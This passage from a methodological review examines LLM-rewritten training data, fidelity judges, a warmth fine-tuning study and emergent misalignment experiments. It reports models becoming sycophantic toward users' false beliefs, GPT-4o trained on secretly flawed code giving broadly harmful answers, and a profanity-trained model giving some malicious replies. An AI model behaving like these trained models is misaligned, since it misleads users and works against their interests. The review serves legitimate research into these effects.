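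The table shows each measure's correlation with human ratings of content preservation. The middle column is the average over five older datasets of machine-made rewrites.

| Measure | Older datasets | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B as a fidelity judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

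On the older data, BERTScore looked slightly better than the judge. On the new set it was nearly useless, and BLEU tended to score the faulty rewrites higher. The new set was designed to be hard for similarity measures, so they would do better on an ordinary corpus. But a counterfactual corpus resembles the new set in the way that matters, because it also combines a large intended change of style with occasional small errors. Pauli and colleagues attribute the judge's success to its instructions, which named the intended change of style and so allowed it to ignore differences due to that change.

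### How good are fidelity judges?

A judge with a correlation of 0.82 may still be unreliable for some kinds of drift. The errors in that test set were substitutions, deletions and inventions of key information, such as naming a first lady instead of a president. Few careful readers would miss an error like that, but changes in how confidently a claim is stated are harder to spot.

Chen and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on edited scientific claims. The judges graded whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits kept the claim's meaning and changed only its format, register or word order. Others made the claim broader or firmer, and three human annotators confirmed the direction of each change. At comparable settings, the judges kept the same verdict on 94.5% of the edits that preserved meaning, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. They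 detected 44.5% of stronger quantifiers (such as "some" becoming "all") and 21.0% of removed hedges. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the altered claims overall.

These figures probably understate what a fidelity judge can do. Most of the seven were small, cheap models, and they graded sentences for overclaiming instead of comparing a rewrite with its source. The study still gives a reason to distrust the usual evidence that a judge works, which is that its verdicts stay the same after harmless edits. A judge that approves everything would also pass that test. To learn whether a judge detects drift, the experimenter has to plant known errors, including removed hedges, among the rewrites and count how many the judge finds.

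Comparing the two texts directly can work better. Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini the source and the rewrite side by side, without saying which was which, and asked which expressed its main finding with more certainty. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the preference reversed. They then asked 129 people to judge 240 pairs. The model's answers correlated with the average human judgement at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, though neither correlation was very strong.

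Judges also perform poorly on long and technical texts. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote a separate parser for each of 52 document types. The recipe parser extracts ingredients, quantities and steps, so it treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. General similarity measures and a GPT-5.4 judge explained at most 25% of the variation in the parsers' scores. A program that extracts and compares content is the safer check when that content has a regular structure, as doses, dates and code do.

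Finally, judges can react to the trait itself, for instance by marking down a rewrite because it contains profanity. A second judge from another developer helps only if it does not make the same errors.

### Disagreement among people

Researchers test every other method against human ratings, but the reliability of those ratings depends on the question. Raters of the deliberately faulty rewrites reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1. Belem and colleagues measured an alpha of about 0.25 when raters judged which text sounded more certain.

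Raters sometimes disagree because they define a change in meaning differently, not because they are careless. Chen and colleagues found that their three annotators agreed almost completely that changes of format, register or word order left a claim intact, but disagreed about added descriptions of something the text had already named. In one batch of 46 such pairs, one annotator considered 32 of the claims changed, while the other two almost never did. The same question arises with the cold version of the rice answer, which drops the words "the bacterium" before *Bacillus cereus*. Hiring more raters would not resolve this, so the written instructions have to say whether such details count as content.

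### How far do rewriters drift?

Most measurements of drift concern plain paraphrasing, where only the wording is supposed to change. Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings, each a single sentence. GPT-5.4 nano changed the expressed certainty least often, in 37.5% of its paraphrases, while Llama 3.3 70B changed it in 64%. When the models rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times*, they changed the certainty in 44% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Human-written news sentences about the same findings differed in certainty from their sources 24% of the time, according to the same judge. In radiology reports, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 24% to 38% of sentences.

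Using a larger model did not eliminate the problem. In the news task, the rate was 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its nano version. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The exact percentages should be read with caution, because they include slight shifts and come from a judge on a question where people disagree. The direction of the shifts is firmer evidence, because random misjudgements would produce as many apparent increases in certainty as decreases. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and up to three times as often on the radiology reports. Llama 3.3, by contrast, raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific findings and was more likely to lower it on the radiology reports.

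Other rewriters drift in the opposite direction, toward more hedging. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that a rewriter told to preserve meaning often inserted hedges before numbers, turning "30%" into "roughly 30%". Because the direction varies, experimenters have to measure it for their own rewriter, instruction and corpus, and can't borrow a correction from another study.

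Even light editing can reverse a point. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. When told to make minimal edits, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts.

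The study also compared embeddings of the essays before and after editing. The students' own revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while all three models moved them further and in a common direction. This is good evidence that the models edit in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they change the meaning in similar ways, because embeddings reflect both meaning and style. The models were also given an expert's comments on each essay, some of which asked for changes to the content. The reversed sentences show that serious errors occur, but the study does not establish how often.

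Better instructions reduce drift somewhat. Belem and colleagues added instructions to the paraphrasing prompt to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and leave the certainty unchanged. Together, these lowered the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 51% to 40%. An instruction to "keep every expression of doubt" is therefore worth including, but the rewrites still need checking.

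### Repeated rewriting

Some experimental designs rewrite a text twice, changing a trait and then changing it back, so it matters whether drift accumulates. Belem and colleagues found that most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase when the texts were scientific findings. In radiology reports, the change kept growing with further paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

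Longer chains of rewrites can keep drifting or settle into a cycle. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* followed news articles through 100 rounds of rephrasing by three small models. The share of claims supported by the original declined steadily and was still changing at the end. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, over 15 rounds, models settled into alternating between a few versions of the same text. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), when the models chose their words with some randomness, some chains kept drifting and others entered a cycle. A text that has settled into a cycle is not necessarily faithful, since the repeated versions may contain an error.

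Findings on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, also conflict. Low temperatures slowed the loss of facts in the translation chains of *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. But removing randomness made the distortion of certainty worse in all five models that Belem and colleagues tested, mostly by making the text more confident. This may be because a model's most probable wording tends to be accurate about names and events but more assertive than the source. If so, lowering the temperature reduces scattered factual errors but makes rewrites consistently overstate the source's certainty.

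Larger edits do more damage. Laban and colleagues had models carry out demanding tasks on real documents, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files and then merging them again. The three best models had lost 3% to 6% of the content after two edits, and about 25% on average after 20. Changing the tone of a short reply is far easier, so these figures do not predict how much a warmth rewrite would lose. They do show that models that perform similarly well at first can differ widely later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had both kept about 91% after two edits, but ended at 48% and 64%.

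### When a classifier changes its answer

Another way to look for drift is to run a classifier on both versions and see whether its label changes. A simpler version of a news sentence should have the same topic and sentiment as the original. In *Simpler becomes Harder*, Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024) tested 11 models this way on English, German and Italian texts that people had simplified or matched with simpler versions. The models gave the two versions different labels about 20% of the time on average, and up to 50% on English news.

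Anschütz and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were fragile, and some of their evidence supports this. In an example they wrote themselves, replacing "conference" with "science meeting" changed the emotion that a classifier assigned to a neutral sentence. Many of the sentiment changes were also small. When they counted only shifts of at least two steps on a five-step scale, the rate of change fell by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-3.5, then a leading model, changed its labels somewhat less often than the specialised classifiers, but it also changed them more often as the simplification became stronger.

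That last pattern also fits the opposite explanation. Stronger simplifications sometimes drop information, and earlier research found factual errors even in simplifications that people had checked. If a sentence has lost the detail that made it sad, a classifier that stops labelling it sad is correct. The amount of rewording does not show which explanation is right, because it correlated only weakly, at about 0.34, with the number of classifiers that changed their labels.

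Human labels for both versions of each sentence would help separate these explanations. If people give both versions the same label but the classifier does not, the classifier is at fault, whereas if people's labels also change, the content has drifted. As a further control, paraphrasing each sentence without simplifying it would show how often rewording alone changes the labels. Without such checks, an experimenter who uses a sentiment classifier to audit rewrites will not know whether a 20% change in labels comes from a bad rewriter or a bad classifier.

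### How many rewrites to check

Since no automatic method is sufficient, someone has to read a sample. The size of the sample limits what a clean result can show. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of their warmth study, fine-tuned models on 3,667 rewritten replies. Suppose an auditor draws 50 of these at random and finds no faults. If a fraction p of all the replies is faulty, the probability of drawing 50 good ones is about (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

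(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Finding no faults in 50 replies is therefore compatible with a fault rate of up to 5.8%, or about 213 of the 3,667 replies. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the sample size, gives 6%. If the auditor finds one fault in the 50, the bound rises to about 9%. To lower it to 1%, the auditor would need to read about 300 replies and find no faults.

This assumes that the auditor detects every fault. If the auditor is a model that detects only a share s of them, the bound on p rises to 0.058/s. At the 21% detection rate for removed hedges, that is about 28%, or more than 1,000 replies. The two tasks differ, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why planting known errors matters as much as enlarging the sample.

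The faults may also be concentrated in the replies that matter most. Suppose one reply in ten corrects a user's mistake. A random sample of 50 will contain about five corrections, and even if all five are sound, the upper bound on the fault rate among corrections is 45%. An experimenter who wants to know whether warmth makes models agree with mistaken users should sample corrections separately and check more of them than a random sample would include.

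### Faults that lean one way

Two corpora with the same number of faults can affect a model very differently if the faults in one lean in the same direction. For example, a clean audit cannot rule out 213 faulty replies. If each is equally likely to be more or less confident than its source, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the typical imbalance is the square root of 213, or about 15 replies (0.4% of the corpus). If every faulty reply is less confident, the imbalance is all 213 replies (5.8%). In a larger corpus with the same fault rate, the random imbalance is a smaller share, while the consistent one remains at 5.8%.

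A model can learn random errors in the rewrites, such as a wrong dose. But scattered errors mainly add noise or weaken what the data teaches, while errors that consistently lean in one direction teach the model something else, which the experimenter may mistake for the effect of the trait.

By this reasoning, the improved prompt in the study by Belem and colleagues helped experimenters more than the fall from 51% to 40% suggests, because its request to preserve certainty also brought increases and decreases roughly into balance. However, an average change of zero can hide opposite shifts in different parts of the corpus. With the original prompts, most of the models raised the certainty of at least half of the most tentative findings and lowered it for 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. If such shifts balanced exactly, the corpus would be as confident as before on average, but tentative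 and well-supported claims would sound more alike, so a model trained on it would have less chance to learn when to hedge.

If the warm and cold rewrites shift the meaning in the same way, that shift largely cancels in the comparison between the two arms, as the rewriter's imprint does. Shifts that depend on the trait are the greater danger. A warm rewrite may soften "This is wrong" to "This may not be quite right", while a cold rewrite may make a gentle correction firmer. The two arms then differ in how firmly they correct people as well as in warmth, and the difference in firmness is the sum of both shifts.

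## What did a warmer tone do to accuracy?

Ibrahim and colleagues used rewritten text to test whether training a model to sound warmer makes it less accurate. They expected it would, because people often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone to stay on good terms, so warmth and agreement tend to appear together in human writing. A model trained on such writing may have linked the two. Fine-tuning it on warm replies could then also make it more agreeable, even if every reply is correct.

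### Making the warm models

The replies came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users donated. Ibrahim and colleagues filtered out obscene material and sorted the rest into six types: refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else. They sampled equally from each type, which gave 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They kept refusals because leaving them out might have taught the models to stop refusing.

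GPT-4o then rewrote every reply, following instructions printed in the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues. It was told to write like someone's "closest and most supportive friend", using empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, an informal style, contractions and the word "we". It also had to preserve all facts, leave code and quotations alone, add no new formatting and avoid making the reply much longer. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with their sources. Even if all 50 were sound, the fault rate across all the rewrites could still be almost 6%.

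They fine-tuned five models, all released in 2024 and since superseded: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. For the four open models they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The added matrices had rank 8, the learning rate was 0.00001, and each batch held 16 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which adjusts all the parameters and lets customers change the learning rate only by a multiplier.

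To track warmth during training, the researchers had each model answer 1,500 other ShareGPT prompts and scored the answers with a measure called SocioT Warmth. In simplified form it is

W(x) = log P(x | warm opening) − log P(x | cold opening)

Here x is an answer, and P is the probability that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, assigns to it after an opening such as "My friend said" (warm) or "The stranger said" (cold). The scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the version saved after two passes.

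This score may partly measure length. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, asked people to rate the empathy of pairs of replies and checked whether the score ranked them in the same order. The orders matched for only 31% of pairs (guessing would give 50%). For pairs of similar length, the score did no better than guessing, and when one reply was empathetic and the other short and neutral, the orders matched just 12% of the time. "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a two-sentence message of sympathy scored 0.091. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues wrote shorter answers than the originals, which alone could have raised their scores. But people also rated those answers as warmer, so the training evidently did make the models warmer, even if the score is a poor measure of how much.

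### More errors, especially with false beliefs

Each model answered questions from four tests before and after warmth training. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers rephrased as queries about a relative. They drew 500 questions from each of these three. The fourth test, which they called Disinfo, consists of 125 questions about conspiracy theories from a larger benchmark called MASK. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a reference. In a sample, its grades matched those of two human raters 90% and 86% of the time.

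The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for the model and the test. In an example from a summary by Ibrahim and colleagues, most models dismiss the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm one responded that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

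The researchers then added a personal remark to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately". The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the remark expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when it expressed admiration for the model. Remarks expressing anger, happiness or closeness made no clear difference.

In another condition, the user also stated a false belief, for example that the capital of France is London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals'. Most of this gap comes from the warm models' general loss of accuracy. The regression in the preprint put the gap at 7.6 points without a stated belief and 11.0 with one, so the extra readiness to go along with the user accounts for about 3.4 points.

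The abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, a range entirely above the average of 7.43. The preprint's detailed results help explain the difference. They cover 90 combinations of model, personal remark and presence or absence of a false belief, each averaged over the four tests. The increases run from 0.2 to 27.5 points. About a third reach 10 points, and nearly all of those come from Mistral Small and Qwen. The abstract's range therefore describes the worst cases, but the University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), presents it as the general result.

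The table shows the increase in errors, in percentage points, for four of the conditions.

| Model | Question alone | With false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The average effect of sadness does not hold for every model. Sadness widened the gap a great deal in both Llama models and in Qwen, but narrowed it in Mistral Small and GPT-4o. Llama 8B lost almost no accuracy on questions without a personal remark.

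The differences between models also make the averages less precise. The significance tests treat each of about 440,000 answers as an observation, but there is only one warm version of each model. If each of the five models counts as one observation instead, the average increase is 6.8 points for the question alone (95% confidence interval about −0.4 to 13.9) and 8.6 points with a false belief (3.2 to 14.0). All five models show an increase in both conditions, so the direction is fairly secure, but the size of the effect in another model is uncertain.

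### Which explanations do the controls rule out?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on two standard benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Four of the five models scored about as well as before on both, although GPT-4o lost 2 points on MMLU. Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU, so general damage remains a possible explanation for that model but is unlikely for the others. The researchers conclude that warmth training changes how models balance accuracy against other aims in open conversation, but they don't establish which features of a task make this change appear.

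They also tested whether the training had weakened the models' safeguards. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusal rates changed by no more than 2 points. Other tests may give different results. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) applied similar warm rewriting to four small models and found that two became easier to trick into harmful answers.

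The warm models' shorter answers account for only about half a point of their increase in errors. Their answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and the grader accepted an answer if any part of it was correct, so longer answers had more chances to be accepted. But each extra 100 characters was associated with only 0.32 points fewer errors, and adjusting for length reduced the average increase from 7.43 points to 6.99. The adjustment covers only the test answers, so it does not show whether differences in length between the warm and original training texts affected what the models learned.

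The controls do not account for changes in how often the models refused to answer. The researchers excluded refusals from the analysis except on Disinfo, where they counted them as correct. On MedQA, the original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 prompts and the warm version refused 50. If the extra questions the warm version answered were hard, they would have raised its error rate even if its other answers were just as good. Even if all 583 extra answers were wrong, though, they would have added only about 3 points to the error rate on MedQA and less than 1 to the average over the four tests.

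The most informative control was an *opposite-direction rewrite*, which shifts the target trait in the other direction. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They always made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. If the choice of conversations, fine-tuning itself or any change of style were enough to make models inaccurate, the cold models should have lost accuracy as the warm ones did.

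This shows that warm and cold text have different effects, but not how much of the difference is due to warmth. Suppose the effects simply add. Let f be the change in errors from fine-tuning on these conversations in a neutral tone, w the further change from warmth and c the further change from coldness. Then

warm model − original = f + w

cold model − original = f + c

and subtracting one from the other leaves w − c. For questions without a personal remark or false belief, the preprint's figures for Llama 70B are +4.8 points for the warm model and −7.1 for the cold one, so w − c is 11.9. If coldness has no effect of its own, fine-tuning on these conversations made the model more accurate, and warmth then did 11.9 points of harm. If the cold style is what improved the model, warmth did less harm than that. In the extreme case where f is 4.8, it did none. For Qwen the figures are +9.7 and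 +1.2. There, a cold style that makes no difference would put the harm from warmth at 8.5 points.

Finally, the researchers instructed the original versions of Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to be warm, without any fine-tuning. This involves no rewritten text, so faulty rewrites cannot explain any increase in errors. Qwen's error rate rose by 4.1 points on the question alone and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief, but Llama 70B's fell by 4.4 and 0.5 points. Shi and colleagues gave the same instructions to two other models, with equally mixed results. Llama 8B fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA but rose from 39% to 65% on GSM8K, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it to organise its reasoning. These results therefore support the training result for some models but not for others.

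### Warm and cold are not mirror images

The cold instructions did more than reverse the warm ones. They told GPT-4o to be concise and direct, to deliver information efficiently, and to remove reassurance, encouragement, exclamation marks and every "we". Asking for concision doesn't reverse the warm instructions, which also discouraged extra length. The two sets of replies therefore probably differ in directness as well as friendliness. Training on direct answers could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to coldness, which is one way c could be negative.

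The warm instructions also told GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, which might do harm by itself. A model that learns to tell people their feelings make sense may treat their beliefs the same way. Whether validation is part of warmth is debatable. A third version that is friendly but never validates would help to show whether friendliness or validation matters.

The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o were trained at different learning rates as well as on different text. Ibrahim and colleagues set the learning-rate multiplier to 0.25 for the warm version and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was more prone to abrupt drops and instability. They chose both values so that the warmth scores would change in step with those of the open models. Matching the models this way is reasonable, but it relies on a score that Shi and colleagues found unreliable. The lower learning rate also makes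 the cold GPT-4o a weaker control, because a model that changes less has less opportunity to get worse. Qwen and Llama 70B don't have this problem, since their warm and cold versions used identical settings.

The cold replies may also be the product of two rewrites. According to the preprint's appendix, GPT-4o first made the warm replies and then removed the warmth from them. The main text of the *Nature* article says only that the replies were in a cold style and does not give the order.

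If the appendix describes the final procedure, the cold replies were made by rewriting the warm ones, which makes the cold arm a better control for content drift than it first appears. Suppose the first rewrite turned "This is wrong" into "This may not be quite right, and that's completely okay". Removing the reassurance would leave "This may not be quite right", which is still less firm than the original. Facts that the first rewrite lost or altered would be missing from the cold text too. Since the cold models stayed accurate, faults that survived into the cold text cannot explain why the warm models got worse. But the second rewrite may have repaired some of the damage. A model told to be direct might turn "may not be quite right" back into "is wrong", and the two arms would then differ in firmness as well as warmth. Comparing all three versions of the replies would show how often this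 happened.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold styles "may differ along dimensions beyond warmth alone". They conclude that changes related to warmth "probably drive" the loss of accuracy, but they do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect. The evidence supports their careful wording rather than the unqualified claim in the University of Oxford's press release that "Warmth itself is the cause".

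### Fine-tuning without a change of tone

An arm trained on the original replies would help measure f, and Shi and colleagues added one in October 2026. They rebuilt the ShareGPT corpus at almost ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The first kept the original replies. The second had replies rewritten to be warm, using the instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues had given to unmodified models. In the third, the tone depended on the subject: direct for factual questions, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for high-stakes topics and warm for emotional ones.

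They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3, all with 8 billion parameters, on each version. The table shows scores on versions of the four main accuracy tests from the earlier study, averaged over the three models. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
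| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| MASK | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

On the three knowledge tests, the models' scores fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm replies. Both drops are similar to the 6.8-point rise in errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The whole drop therefore appeared in these models without any change of tone. Shi and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift, a mismatch between training and test data. ShareGPT consists of long, varied chats, while the tests consist of single factual questions. Researchers who compared the warm models only with the models before training would have attributed the drop to warmth.

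The same thing may not have happened in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues trained on about five times as many conversations, even counting both passes in the earlier study, and used twice the learning rate, so their fine-tuning had more opportunity to do damage. The earlier study's cold arm is also evidence against a large f in that experiment. Cold training left Qwen's accuracy almost unchanged, so if fine-tuning alone had lowered it by 6 points, the cold style must have raised it by nearly as much. That is possible, but it would be something of a coincidence.

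The comparison with unrewritten replies also has a weakness, because only the warm text has been through a rewriter. The original replies came from an early ChatGPT. If a later model improved them while making them warmer, the improvement could hide some harm from the warmth. A placebo rewrite would separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of warmth. The version with tone matched to the subject is a partial substitute, because its factual answers were rewritten to be direct instead of warm. It did no better than the warm version on the three knowledge tests. Shi and colleagues report only one score for each model and version, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

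The study also provides little evidence about the conditions in which Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effects. Its knowledge tests used multiple-choice questions or required an exact match with the reference answer, and users did not state false beliefs about the questions. A separate test measured whether models sided with the user's opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. Llama already chose the user's opinion 96% of the time before any fine-tuning, so warmth could hardly increase that rate.

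A uniformly warm tone does seem to hurt performance on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for instance when a user demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Models trained with tone matched to the subject scored 15 points higher on average than the warm ones, and higher in all three cases. Part of this advantage may come from the firm replies to users' mistakes, which gave the models practice in disagreeing. Results also varied widely between models. Qwen3 more than doubled its score with every version of the training data, while Llama and the DeepSeek model scored lower after training on the warm replies.

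A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took 4,803 questions, most of them from the training portions of datasets related to the tests, and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers, one all warm and one matched in tone to the subject. After training on the warm answers, the three models stayed within 3 points of their original scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, but fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK. The stable scores show that a model can become warmer without losing factual knowledge. But the training also gave the models practice on questions like those in the tests, and the experiment had no version with neutral answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of warmth.

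The researchers then added emotional sentences to the test questions for the Llama and DeepSeek models. On the three knowledge tests, these sentences lowered the warm models' scores by about 2 points on average, and the original models' scores by about 1. This difference is much smaller than the one Ibrahim and colleagues found with sadness, but the warm models here had lost little accuracy to begin with. Shi and colleagues conclude that distribution shift, not warmth, is the root cause of the damage. Their results support this for factual knowledge in small models after heavy fine-tuning, but the losses on MASK make the conclusion too strong as a general claim.

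The user messages in the training data may matter as much as the tone of the replies. Cheung and Yang rewrote users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and paired them with warm replies that calmed the situation down. All four of their models became warmer than the originals and harder to trick into harmful answers. If models learn to be agreeable because warmth and agreement usually occur together, training text in which a warm speaker holds firm should weaken the link between the two.

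## Can a change of style alone make a model misaligned?

Warmth training made some models less accurate, but fine-tuning can do worse. It can make a model *misaligned*, so that it encourages violence, deceives users or otherwise acts against human values. Researchers first saw this after training models on harmful content, and it is much less clear whether harmless content in an unusual style can have the same effect. In the most direct test, a model trained on encyclopedia-style answers full of swearing became rude and occasionally malicious. However, the experiment was small, and the two conditions it compared differed in more than the swearing.

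### Insecure code and its controls

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. In the standard example, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge (another copy of GPT-4o) scored the answers from 0 to 100. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

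Two control arms help to locate the cause.

| Arm | User's request | Model's answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary coding help | Flawed code | Yes |
| Secure code | Ordinary coding help | Sound code | Nothing similar |
| Insecure code on request | Asks for flawed code, for example for teaching | The same flawed code | Nothing similar |

The last arm changes the context but keeps the answer the same, so flawed code alone can't explain the harm. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent behind an answer. Secretly adding a flaw to someone's code suggests malice if they asked for ordinary help, but giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it does not.

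Neither control tests style. Secure code differs from insecure code in content, and the teaching arm changes what the user asks for.

### Encyclopedia answers with swearing

The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an attempt to change only the wording of the answers. According to the post, chatbots avoid swearing even when a user asks them to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant. Swearing therefore goes against their training, though it isn't harmful in itself.

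The author had the small Llama 3.1 8B answer requests to "tell me about" randomly chosen Wikipedia topics. The assistant built into Colab, Google's programming service, then rewrote the answers with frequent swearing and was told to keep the facts and advice. Some rewrites also insulted the reader or the people they described. To remove these, the author kept a rewrite only if two models, the Colab assistant and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, agreed that it added swearing and nothing else objectionable, such as hostility, speculation or slurs on a culture. This filter also rejected many acceptable rewrites and left about 2,000. The author read 30 of these and found them satisfactory.

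Even if a check of 30 rewrites found no faults, up to 9.5% of the 2,000, or about 190, could still be faulty. But a few rewrites that remained hostile probably can't explain a broad change in behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on good and bad answers mixed in varying proportions. The model became misaligned only when bad answers made up at least 25% of the mix for health advice, or at least 75% for code. Llama 8B may have a different threshold.

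The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the original answers and another on the profane ones, then asked both the questions from Betley and colleagues. The profane model behaved very differently, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The first, which the author acknowledges, is that the control arm kept all the original answers, including those whose rewrites had failed review. The control model therefore trained on more text, and on topics that the profane arm had lost. If the reviewers tended to reject rewrites about peoples and places, for example, the profane arm would contain less about them. The author doubts that this matters much in practice, and may be right, but could easily have removed the unmatched originals.

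The second weakness, which may be more serious, is that the profane answers may differ from the originals in more than swearing. Llama wrote the originals, so training on them required little change, but another model rewrote them to add the profanity. A placebo rewrite, in which the Colab assistant rephrased the answers politely, would have separated the effect of swearing from the effect of learning another model's prose.

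### Judge bias against swearing

A judge that penalizes swearing will rate some harmless answers as misaligned because of their language. Suppose it wrongly fails 1% of harmless plain answers and 10% of harmless profane ones. If two models give only harmless answers, but one always swears and the other never does, their measured misalignment rates would differ by 9 percentage points. Sampling more answers would make this false difference look more certain.

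The profanity experiment ran into this problem. In one case, a user said they were bored, and the model replied with a profane but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault. The judge gave it 10 out of 100. The experiment then switched to another judge, with explicit instructions that profanity does not count as misalignment if the underlying message is harmless.

To check the new judge, the author had it score 500 random texts from the original answers, the accepted rewrites and the rejected ones. The accepted rewrites and their sources are counterfactual pairs that were supposed to be equally harmless, so if the rewrites score lower, the difference measures the judge's bias. The bias shrank but did not disappear. It seemed smallest where a rewrite only added swear words, and larger where the whole answer was gruff or sassy.

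The author therefore read the 75 answers that the judge had rated most misaligned, and asked family members to check 10 of these decisions. Only 10 of the 75 answers were clearly malicious, and 2 more were selfish but not malicious. The other 63, or 84%, were neither. The scores also distinguished little between answers. For example, two answers in which the model was offered a wish both scored 0. In one, the model wanted an unredacted FBI file about the rock band The Doors. In the other, it wanted help finding a woman who had left, which could be dangerous for her.

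The control model gave no malicious answers, so the profane training probably did some harm. But the 75 answers were the ones the judge rated worst, and the author does not report the total number of answers, so 10 out of 75 is not a misalignment rate. The person sorting them knew they came from the profane model, and each arm had only one training run.

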